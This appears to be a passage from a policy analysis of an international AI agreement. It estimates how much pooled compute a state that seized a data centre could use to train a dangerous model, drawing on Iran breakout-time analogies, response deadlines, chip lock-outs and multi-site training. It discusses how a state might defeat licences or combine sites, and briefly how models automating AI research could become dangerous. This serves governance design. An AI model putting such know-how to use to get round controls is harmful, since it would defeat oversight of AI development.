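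So a site with slow connections would have a lower useful rate than its chips are capable of, and its host could argue for a higher cap. Granting that would be risky, because a state that seized the site could bring in better network equipment, which is probably easier to stockpile than AI chips. The state could also train a dense model, which needs less of this traffic.

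## How much compute a seizing state would need

The danger threshold F is the hardest input to estimate. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several compute thresholds between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, but none was meant as an estimate of F.

### Thresholds in the draft treaty and in law

The MIRI draft starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also let the Technical Body see whether algorithms were improving despite the research ban.

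Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24, below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, to leave a buffer in case algorithms improved. A run of that size would cost about a million dollars.

Older models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. They had published the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues thought a treaty could still stop people from modifying them heavily.

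Legal thresholds are higher. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to evaluate and report on it. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model".

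*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats compute thresholds as a filter that identifies potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating the thresholds. Most models that cross a legal threshold turn out to be acceptable, so we can infer very little from the American figure about where lawmakers thought the danger began.

### How large training runs have become

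The draft's ban would have covered several models that anyone can download. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems step by step, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

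The largest runs are about a hundred times bigger. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The largest run with a public estimate trained Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest undisclosed runs of 2026 may well exceed 10^27 FLOP.

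More compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is among the strongest models with public weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Pre-training would have taken about 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used the same amount of data as for K2, or about 2.5 × 10^25 if it used 40 trillion tokens. Either figure is a small fraction of Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI's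 *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

### Is 10^24 too strict?

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one critic calculated how long a cluster at its limit for unmonitored use, 16 H100s, would take to match the largest training runs. At half their 16-bit speed, the chips would need 1,981 years to do 5 × 10^26 operations. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought the limit could safely rise to about 64 chips, which would take 50 years to reach the frontier even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. At 8-bit speed, the 16 chips would need about 990 years, which hardly affects the argument.

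Most of the disagreement comes from using 5 × 10^26 as the target instead of 10^24, as a co-author of the draft replied. MIRI defends the lower number mainly by arguing that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Developers have "scaling laws", which relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. But these don't show what a model with a given score will be able to do, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

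MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It accepts that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but thinks they may be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expected that a treaty would take one or two years to come into force, and that models of any given size would improve in that time. It describes even 10^24 as a "gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available before the agreement.

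The fog argument supports caution, but it supports 10^23 FLOP just as well as 10^24. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if 10^20 FLOP were enough, a single H100 could perform that much computation in about 28 hours, and no treaty could be enforced. Governments would do better to plan for the cases where a limit can work. MIRI also considered enforcement, but gave it little weight.

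Models trained with up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP have not caused a catastrophe in ordinary use, so with the algorithms of 2025, a model trained from scratch would probably need more training compute than that to cause one. This is weaker evidence about a model held by a government that has removed the model's safeguards and is trying to build a more dangerous successor.

A treaty also doesn't have to use the same number for its ban and its cap. The ban can be very strict because its main drawback is that developers lose the chance to train new models. Using 10^24 as F in the cap would split the pool into pieces of 129 H100-equivalents for a 90-day deadline. Governments could reasonably ban training above 10^24 and still calculate the cap from a higher F if they believed a host that broke the ban would need much more compute to do serious harm.

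### Starting from existing weights

In estimating 1,981 years, the critic also assumes that the host would train a model from scratch. A host that seizes a data centre could download Kimi K3 or use a closed model stored on the site, since the pool's chips are meant to run existing models. It would then need compute only for further training.

If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and training compute simply adds up, a host that has a model trained on 10^25 FLOP would still need another 9 × 10^25, so the existing weights would save it only a tenth of the compute. With Grok 4's weights, it would need no more compute. In practice, further training often differs from the original training and can add new abilities with much less compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial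 training.

Turning an ordinary chatbot into a reasoning model can take little compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, which had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's total is about 4 × 10^24, so the extra training took something like 10^24 FLOP (both totals are rounded, so the difference is rough). On 10,000 H100-equivalents at the conventional rate, that would take about 28 hours. Reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy, however, and at the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for it, the same training would take 6 to 23 days.

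Fine-tuning on good examples can take even less compute. *No Second Run* (2026), from the Chinese research groups SII and Xinxu AI, describes a small model pre-trained on 11.8 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on only 6 billion, about 0.05% as many. The model beat several fully post-trained rivals on average across four tests of agentic (multi-step) tasks. This result overstates what fine-tuning alone can do, because the pre-training data included 134 billion tokens of agentic material.

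Leading developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than the base model's pre-training had taken. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had 10 to 25 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, plus reinforcement learning on a similar scale. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so this would put the reinforcement learning alone above 10^26. Neither source is strong, but both suggest that improving an existing model now takes well over the 10^24 FLOP used for R1.

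Reinforcement learning also shows signs of diminishing returns. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more inference, which lets the model generate more text before it answers. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds at smaller scales, ten times as much training gives the same gain as only about three times as much inference. Early gains took little compute because developers started from a very low base.

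Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests why reinforcement learning is so inefficient. A model may have to generate a million tokens to attempt a long task, and then learns only whether it succeeded. That gives it roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training, where it learns from every token. Epoch AI replied that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

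If Ord is right, a host can't turn an existing model into a superintelligence just by running the usual reinforcement learning for longer. But it may be able to train on a stronger model's output instead, which Epoch AI lists among the ways that developers with little compute catch up. A host with a strong closed model on a seized site could generate as much of that output as its chips allowed, and no company could cut off its access.

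### Compute for experiments

Everything so far counts only the training that goes into the finished model, but developers use much more compute finding out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two for three companies:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total for each $1 of final runs |
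|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

*The last column is the inverse of the share. Z.ai's spending covers mid-2024 to mid-2025, and MiniMax's the year to September 2025.*

At these ratios, a project whose final run takes 10^25 FLOP would need between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in total. That is probably too high even for these companies, because the ratios compare spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs, since experiments leave chips idle more often. The spending totals also include basic research and models the companies never released.

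A host has good reasons to run at least some experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called them essential before a company commits to a long pre-training run. A host working against a deadline might have time for only one full run, and an undetected fault could ruin it.

A seizing state could copy much of what others have learned. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments for this reason, but they call the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax's numbers fit this expectation and Z.ai's do not. Published recipes have since become more detailed. *K2-Horizon* (2026) released six models of up to 375 billion parameters with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A state could follow such a recipe almost step by step, but it would only reproduce a model that already exists.

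*No Second Run* gives an idea of the minimum compute a seizing state would need. It describes a newly formed team that trained a model from scratch in three months. Before the main run, the team made two pilot runs, stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Together they added about a third to the main run's 11.8 trillion. The pilots were worth the extra compute, since the average score over 22 benchmarks after 1 trillion tokens rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 56.8 in the main run.

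Experiments might multiply the total compute needed by about 1.3 to 10. A cautious cap should use the low end of that range, because the host can do some of the work before the seizure. The draft allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and many of the host's engineers may have trained large models before the agreement. Improving an existing model also takes less compute for experiments than building one. A single trial of a new post-training method can take as little as ten hours on one H100.

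### Using the chips without any training

A host may not need to train anything at first if existing models can do AI research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Models that can automate AI research could therefore produce rapid progress in algorithms "through inference alone". Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm, because it could develop a model that would.

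Existing models already do some parts of AI research with people directing them. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. In the *No Second Run* project, AI agents helped trace, in about a month, five faults that spanned the training software, data and settings. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes K3 rewriting a core piece of DeepSeek's software so that it ran in less than half the time. It is less clear how far the models would get alone.

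How many copies could a seized site run? Take 10,000 H100-equivalents and Kimi K3, and count as one copy a single task in progress.

The chips must first hold the model's weights. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 4 bits per parameter, so 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights requires 18 chips, slightly more than the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. A group of 32 chips would have about 1.2 terabytes left as working memory, and the site would have room for 312 such groups. Each group can run many copies of the model at once from a single set of weights.

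The next limit on how many copies of K3 the site could run is speed. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2.1 × 10^11 for K3. Inference uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so a reasonable assumption is 5–20% of peak 16-bit speed, the range Denain and Wu use for reinforcement learning. At that rate the site could generate between 2.4 million and 9.5 million tokens per second. Moonshot's own service delivers 32.9 tokens per second to a user, and at that speed the site could run between 72,000 and 289,000 copies.

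The upper figure is doubtful, and tens of thousands of copies is a safer estimate. At the upper figure, each copy would have only about 1.3 gigabytes of working memory, compared with 5 gigabytes at the lower figure, and copies working on long tasks need a lot of memory to track what they have done. The calculation also ignores the computation needed to read documents and code, which agents do constantly. Epoch AI now compares chips for inference by their memory and connections as well as their speed, because speed alone can be misleading.

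That is still a very large workforce, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. But the copies would also need chips for their experiments. If the host gave half the site to experiments, about 36,000 copies would share 5,000 H100-equivalents, or about a seventh of a chip each. They could write and check code quickly but would wait a long time to find out whether a new training method worked. How much this would slow them down is one of the main uncertainties about automated AI research.

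A lower cap reduces the number of copies the host could run, but a site with 1,290 H100-equivalents, the cap for 10^25 FLOP and 90 days, could still run about 9,000. If a few thousand copies of an existing model were enough to invent much better training methods, the host would need little or no training compute to become dangerous, and F would no longer be a useful basis for a cap. Governments would then have to control which models the pool's chips could run, which Barnett considers substantially harder than restricting training.

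### A range for F

For a host that does need to train, F could plausibly lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

| What the host must do | F | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give an existing strong model a short course of further training | 10^24 | 28 hours |
| Put as much compute into further training as a model like Kimi K3 took to pre-train | 10^25 | 12 days |
| Match the reinforcement learning of the largest closed models | 10^26 | 116 days |
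| Train from scratch beyond the largest run with a public estimate | 10^27 | 3.2 years |

*Times assume 10^15 FLOP per second per H100-equivalent. Reinforcement learning would probably take several times longer.*

The low end assumes that the host has near-frontier weights and a working recipe, and that the best existing models are close to automating AI research. The high end assumes that the host has no useful weights, that a dangerous model would take more compute than any model with a public compute estimate, and that algorithms are no better than those of 2025. If the host also had to run its own experiments at OpenAI's ratio, the total would approach 10^28.

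The assumptions at the high end are harder to defend, because near-frontier weights are already public and the pool's own data centres would store better ones. The strongest argument for a high F is that reinforcement learning may give diminishing returns, so a large improvement on today's models would need a much larger base model. Governments that found this convincing might choose 10^26. A cautious government would use 10^25 or less, which for a 90-day deadline means a cap of at most 1,290 H100-equivalents per host.

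## How long a seizing state would have

The 90-day deadline behind the figure of 1,290 is an assumption. How long a host would have depends on how quickly other governments notice the seizure, agree on a response and carry it out. Nobody has had to stop a seizure of AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear arms control, especially the long dispute over Iran's uranium.

### Breakout time

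In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon, and estimates that include this can differ widely. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American intelligence thought Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The two agreed about Iran's equipment, but their estimates were for different weapons. Estimates for AI will diverge in the same way unless governments first agree on a danger threshold.

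Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, extend the term "breakout time" to computing, where it means the time an actor would need for a particular prohibited AI activity, such as making AI chips in secret or building covert data centres. They ask how long North Korea would need to produce a chip in the H100's class, but leave the answer to future research. A host that seizes pooled chips doesn't need to make chips or build a data centre. Its breakout time is the time it needs to restart the chips and train the model, and a cap has to make this longer than the time the other governments need to respond.

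### The one-year target in the Iran deal

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically need about 90%. Iran raises the proportion with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. In 2015 it accepted limits on its centrifuges and its enriched uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published that April, gives the main numbers.

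| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104 (5,060 of them enriching) |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | at least 1 year |

The limit of 5,060 centrifuges was to last ten years and the stockpile limit fifteen. Negotiators aimed for a one-year breakout time and wrote limits that would produce it. The agreement does not explicitly require that breakout time, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*.

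The formula for chips roughly reproduces the centrifuge limit. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains the inputs in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015). Making enough material for one weapon from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, and Iran's basic centrifuge supplied up to 1 unit a year. If the work must take at least a year, Iran can have at most 5,000 ÷ (1 × 1) = 5,000 centrifuges, close to the 5,060 in the deal.

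The stockpile limit was needed because enriched uranium represents work already done. Heinonen calculated that 9,000 centrifuges would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but only three months with Iran's existing stock. Existing model weights give a seizing state a similar head start. An AI agreement cannot limit weights that anyone can download as the 300 kg limit did uranium, so its threshold has to allow for them.

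Critics thought a year was too optimistic. A few days before the White House published its numbers, Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for the 6,500 centrifuges then reported in the press, with a stock of 500 kg. The published limits on centrifuges and stock were both tighter, which partly answers this objection. A more lasting concern was that Iran would store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) points out that North Korea had reversed many similar disabling measures faster than expected. Analysts could not identify any measure that would take Iran more than six months to undo. JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* later estimated that a restored deal would give only 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran could keep its newer, faster centrifuges in storage.

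The official estimate also covered only declared sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) says the US government had thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. By late February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* put breakout time at 3.8 months. In March 2022 an American official said it was as little as one week. The United Nations reimposed sanctions in 2025, and Al-Monitor (2026) describes the deal as effectively dead.

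For more than three years before the strikes of June 2025, Iran could therefore have produced the uranium for a weapon in about a week, yet American intelligence still judged that it was not building one. A short breakout time means that a country has the opportunity to build a weapon, but it is little evidence of whether the country will do so. A cap on pooled chips, however, is meant for the case where the host does seize them.

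### From detection to action

Heinonen argues that breakout time must be long enough to detect a violation and bring the country back into compliance. For chips, it helps to split the response into detection, attribution, decision and action.

Detection should be the fastest step. Heinonen expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst if Iran did not try to hide what it was doing. Concealment would have added months, because laboratories would need at least two months to analyse the first environmental samples and probably another month for a second set. A host that throws out the inspectors is acting openly, so other governments should know within hours if the site is continuously monitored. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up joint monitoring of data-centre perimeters and gates in under two years, probably with ordinary fences and cameras. Until then, detection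 might have to wait for the inspectors' next visit.

Attribution means establishing that the host government is responsible. The chips are on its territory, so this is usually easy, but the host might blame a power failure or a mutiny, or say it had secured the site against terrorists. The MIRI draft's ordinary procedure for explanations takes about a week. Heinonen thought Iran could stall for many months by disputing what counted as a breach.

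Decisions are harder to time. Heinonen allowed the IAEA's board one or two weeks for a formal step such as a referral to the UN Security Council, but warned that administrative delays and disagreements could easily take several months. Governments can act quickly. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium had grown by about half in three months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* says this prompted the American strikes of 22 June. By then, however, Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for almost six years.

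The time needed for action depends on the means:

- Sanctions work over years, if at all. The United States reimposed them on Iran in 2018, and Iran expanded its enrichment the following year.
- Cutting off spare parts would wear a site down slowly. Loss of electricity or water is much faster, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that saboteurs can halt a data centre by attacking either supply. But the host controls its own grid, so other states could simply switch off the power only if they supplied it.
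- Cyber sabotage can take effect in minutes but needs long preparation. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reportedly took years to develop.
- A military strike takes hours or days once forces are in place. A data centre is a large building above ground and should be an easier target than Iran's buried enrichment halls.

Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, urged the US Congress to require the executive branch to prepare graded responses to Iranian violations, up to the full return of sanctions. Graded responses make sense for small breaches, but after a seizure, every step tried and abandoned uses up some of the time left before the deadline.

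The host also loses some time because it must reconnect the chips and load its software before it can train. If the response takes 120 days and the restart takes 30, the deadline T is 90 days. Governments should be careful about counting on a long restart, because the host chooses when to seize the site and can train staff, test software and buy equipment beforehand. If the restart takes only 5 days, T is 115 days and the cap for 10^25 FLOP should be about 1,010 H100-equivalents instead of 1,290.

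The table below compares governments that have prepared for a seizure with governments that have not.

| | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 1 day | 14 days |
| Attribution | 1 day | 7 days |
| Decision | 7 days | 90 days |
| Action | 7 days | 60 days |
| Less restart by the host | −2 days | −2 days |
| **Deadline (T)** | **14 days** | **169 days** |
| Cap for 10^25 FLOP | 8,270 | 685 |

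*Author's own estimates, using Heinonen's figures where they fit. Caps are in H100-equivalents, with every seized chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second.*

Most of the difference comes from the decision, which depends much more on politics than on technology. The action stage assumes somebody is willing to use sabotage or force. If governments tried sanctions first, the unprepared case could easily last more than a year.

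### Why a late response fails

Stopping a training run even slightly after the deadline is too late, because a finished model is very easy to copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even an honest government could not prove to others that it had deleted them all, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

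Late action against a nuclear programme can still help. The June 2025 strikes came when Iran was within about a week of having enough uranium for a weapon. American intelligence judged that the strikes lengthened the time to a finished bomb from three to six months to roughly nine to twelve, according to a Reuters report carried in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). Iran still had to turn the uranium into a weapon, and the strikes damaged the facilities for doing so. Bombing a data centre after a dangerous model exists destroys the chips but leaves any copies of the model elsewhere intact. Other governments would then have to find those copies or control every cluster able to run one.

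An unfinished model is also a problem. Suppose a host with 1,290 H100-equivalents is 80 days into a 90-day run when a strike destroys the site. If the host has saved its progress elsewhere, it keeps almost nine tenths of the training and could finish the rest on 100 hidden H100s in about 129 days. So the response has to keep the host from resuming elsewhere, and the next deadline will be much shorter than the first.

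### How much of the seized capacity would run

If the host can run only a fraction φ of the seized capacity (the usable share), the cap can be higher:

c = F / (φ × r × T)

For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a deadline T of 90 days, assuming that only half the seized capacity will run (φ = 0.5) doubles the cap from 1,290 to about 2,570 H100-equivalents. But a host that gets all of it running reaches the threshold in φ × T, which here is 45 days.

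The usable share, φ, is an average over the whole deadline. A host that starts with half its chips and brings in the rest halfway through has a φ of 0.75. Governments must avoid counting the same delay twice, as both restart time and a lower φ.

Several ordinary shortages could keep chips idle. Foreign engineers might leave, and inexperienced replacements would take longer to diagnose faults. Reflection's staff had to restart the Beam training run 103 times in three weeks, so slower diagnosis could delay a host considerably. Damaged or missing network equipment would stop chips from working together. A site built to draw electricity from a neighbouring country might have to run on whatever the host's own grid could spare. Failed parts would accumulate, though this matters more over a year than over 90 days.

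A determined host can prepare for most of these problems by recruiting engineers and stockpiling equipment. The power supply may be an exception, because a new high-capacity connection is hard to build unnoticed. I expect a prepared host to run most of a modern site, so a cautious cap should use a φ close to 1 unless inspectors can identify a specific obstacle that the host could not remove in time.

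### Expiring licences and remote lock-outs

Governments could try to lower φ by making the chips depend on permission from outside the host country. A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless an authorised body renews its permission, while a remote lock-out lets that body disable the chip by sending a command. After a seizure, an expiring licence has the advantage of not needing a working connection to the site.

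*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, accepts that a host can always take a site by force, and examines who should control the chips' licences. If the host issues them, it can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If other states issue them, a host that leaves can lose the use of its chips, but those states can also shut down the host's lawful work. Several governments could share the power so that none can renew a licence alone, but if renewal must be unanimous, each of them has a veto.

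Even a perfect licence leaves the host some computing time. If each licence lasts 30 days and the host seizes the site just after a renewal, it can run every chip for 30 days. Over a 90-day deadline, φ is then one third, which would raise the cap for 10^25 FLOP to 3,860 chips. If the lock failed at a site with that many chips, the host would reach the threshold in 30 days. Shorter licences reduce the computing time left to the host, but make lawful users more dependent on whoever renews them.

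The technology was still immature in 2025 and 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need periodic authorisation and lock themselves if someone tampers with them, and expects them to replace unprotected chips gradually. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, with a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor that enforces rules on the chip's use. It says early versions may have to compromise on security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such devices conceptual and recommends working on simpler offline licences in parallel. Barnett wrote in 2026 that chip monitoring still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states.

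Chips already in data centres are a further difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that governments would need to manage stocks of AI chips without the new protection. A cap should be set as if those chips could not be locked.

Lock-outs on future chips might justify setting φ below 1, but only after teams working for rival states have had physical possession of the chips and failed to restore them within the deadline. Governments should also not treat φ as the probability that a lock fails. Chips of the same design are likely to share the same weakness, so a host that defeats the lock on one may be able to use nearly all of them. The cap has to be safe in that case, so believing that a lock has a 50% chance of holding does not justify setting φ at 0.5. For now, lock-outs are better used as an extra margin on top of a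 cap calculated with φ at 1.

### Weeks or a year

If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and every chip is usable, a two-week deadline allows each host 8,270 H100-equivalents. A one-year deadline allows only 317, which is less than two 72-chip GB300 racks. The longer deadline makes pooling far more awkward, so governments will be tempted to choose the shorter one.

A host could usefully spend a whole year on one training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the longest worthwhile run at about 4.5 months under current conditions, because a longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. A host cut off from new hardware would gain less by waiting. If only algorithms improve, at threefold a year, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 11 months, and slower progress would make it longer.

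Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives another reason to want many months. Gan models a pause between two countries in which the weaker one might secretly resume development. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need only 5.74, because both countries have kept adding computing capacity. The window for a response is the catch-up time minus the delay in carrying the response out. In Gan's example, both countries find the agreement worthwhile only while this window is at least 6.89 months. The inputs are illustrative, and secret breaches take longer to find than open seizures, so the exact figure should not carry over to seized chips. A fixed cap per host would at least prevent the hardware growth that shortens the window in this model.

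The deadline also determines which responses are possible. A year leaves time for negotiation and for economic pressure to have some effect. With two weeks, governments would have to resort to sabotage or force almost at once, and could start a war if they were mistaken about what had happened at the site.

Before accepting a deadline of weeks, governments should want evidence that they can meet it. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a seizure and who may order a response, with no veto for the host. Unannounced exercises could measure the time from a lost camera signal to a decision. Governments would also need a tested way to stop the chips at each site, such as a power line that another country controls, or forces already within reach. Engineers should also try beforehand to restart a throttled site as fast as they can, to check how long throttling would delay the host.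 A 90-day deadline needs much of the same preparation, since the unprepared response in the table takes almost twice that long.

This evidence would be very hard to produce for the United States or China. Exercises could show that other governments would notice a seizure and reach a decision, but they could hardly show that those governments would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. If other governments would in practice rely on sanctions and restricted supplies, a year is the more realistic assumption. Even a year may be too short, given that Iran kept expanding its enrichment for about six years under American sanctions.

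## Limits per site, limits per country and chips outside the pool

A host government can send soldiers to every data centre on its territory on the same day, so a cap meant to contain a state has to cover the country's total. Suppose an agreement limits each site to 12,900 H100-equivalents but doesn't limit the number of sites. That is the cap for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day deadline. A host with ten full sites would have 129,000 H100-equivalents. If all those chips could work on one training run, the host would reach the threshold in nine days.

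A site cap adds protection beyond a country cap only if the host cannot use several sites together for a single run, or if whoever seizes the chips controls just one site, as a breakaway region, a military unit or an occupying force might.

### How several sites train one model

In each step of ordinary training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to adjust it. To spread the work over two sites, engineers put a full copy of the model at each and give each site half of every batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this data parallelism. Each site calculates a gradient from its half. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and make the same adjustment, so the two copies stay identical. The result is the same as training at one site, and the only loss is the time the chips spend waiting for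 the exchange.

The exchange involves a lot of data. If 12,900 H100-equivalents divided between two sites trained a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, they would process about 20 million tokens per second at the conventional rate. The largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, and a batch of that size would take about three seconds. The gradient takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so each site would have to send that much every three seconds, or about 15 terabits per second (Tbps).

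That is about 250,000 times the upload speed of a typical home connection, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts at 60 megabits per second. But a single pair of optical fibres can carry about 51 Tbps with the equipment Epoch AI assumes. The United States has vast amounts of unused "dark" fibre, and a government could requisition such cables where they exist. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre.

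Very small sites are harder to combine for joint training because each needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. By extrapolation from Reflection's Beam, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 43 terabytes per site for its weights and other training data held in memory, or roughly 540 H100s. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated how many separate clusters a secret developer would need to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. With 16 chips per cluster and the MIRI draft's limit on memory, the developer would need 33,838 clusters, compared with 1,235 if memory and connections were no obstacle. With 128 chips per cluster, those numbers fell to 193 and 155. A site cap of a few dozen chips could therefore obstruct joint training, but it would defeat the purpose of pooling.

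### Synchronising less often

A host without good cables between its sites can let them train separately for longer between exchanges. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, each site takes many training steps on its own copy of the model, then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. A coordinating machine averages the changes from all the sites, applies the average to a shared version of the model, and sends that version back. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data.

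The copies diverge between exchanges because each site adjusts its weights without the other sites' updates. As a result, the averaged model may be worse than one trained in the ordinary way with the same number of operations.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed most of the remaining waiting. They divided the model into 24 fragments and sent one at each step while the chips kept training. Slow or broken sites didn't hold up the rest, because the coordinating machine could go ahead with whichever updates had arrived. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model and eight data centres, conventional training needed links of 198 gigabits per second (Gbps) to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. The new method needed 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps if the sites rounded their updates to 4 bits per number.

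Rounding to 4 bits raised the error on held-out data by only 0.09% in their tests, but 2 bits raised it by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, got a similar result by simulating four sites connected by 1,000 km links. About 5 bits per number were enough, and a site could miss 2% of the exchanges with little effect. Reddy tested a network with only 22,000 parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

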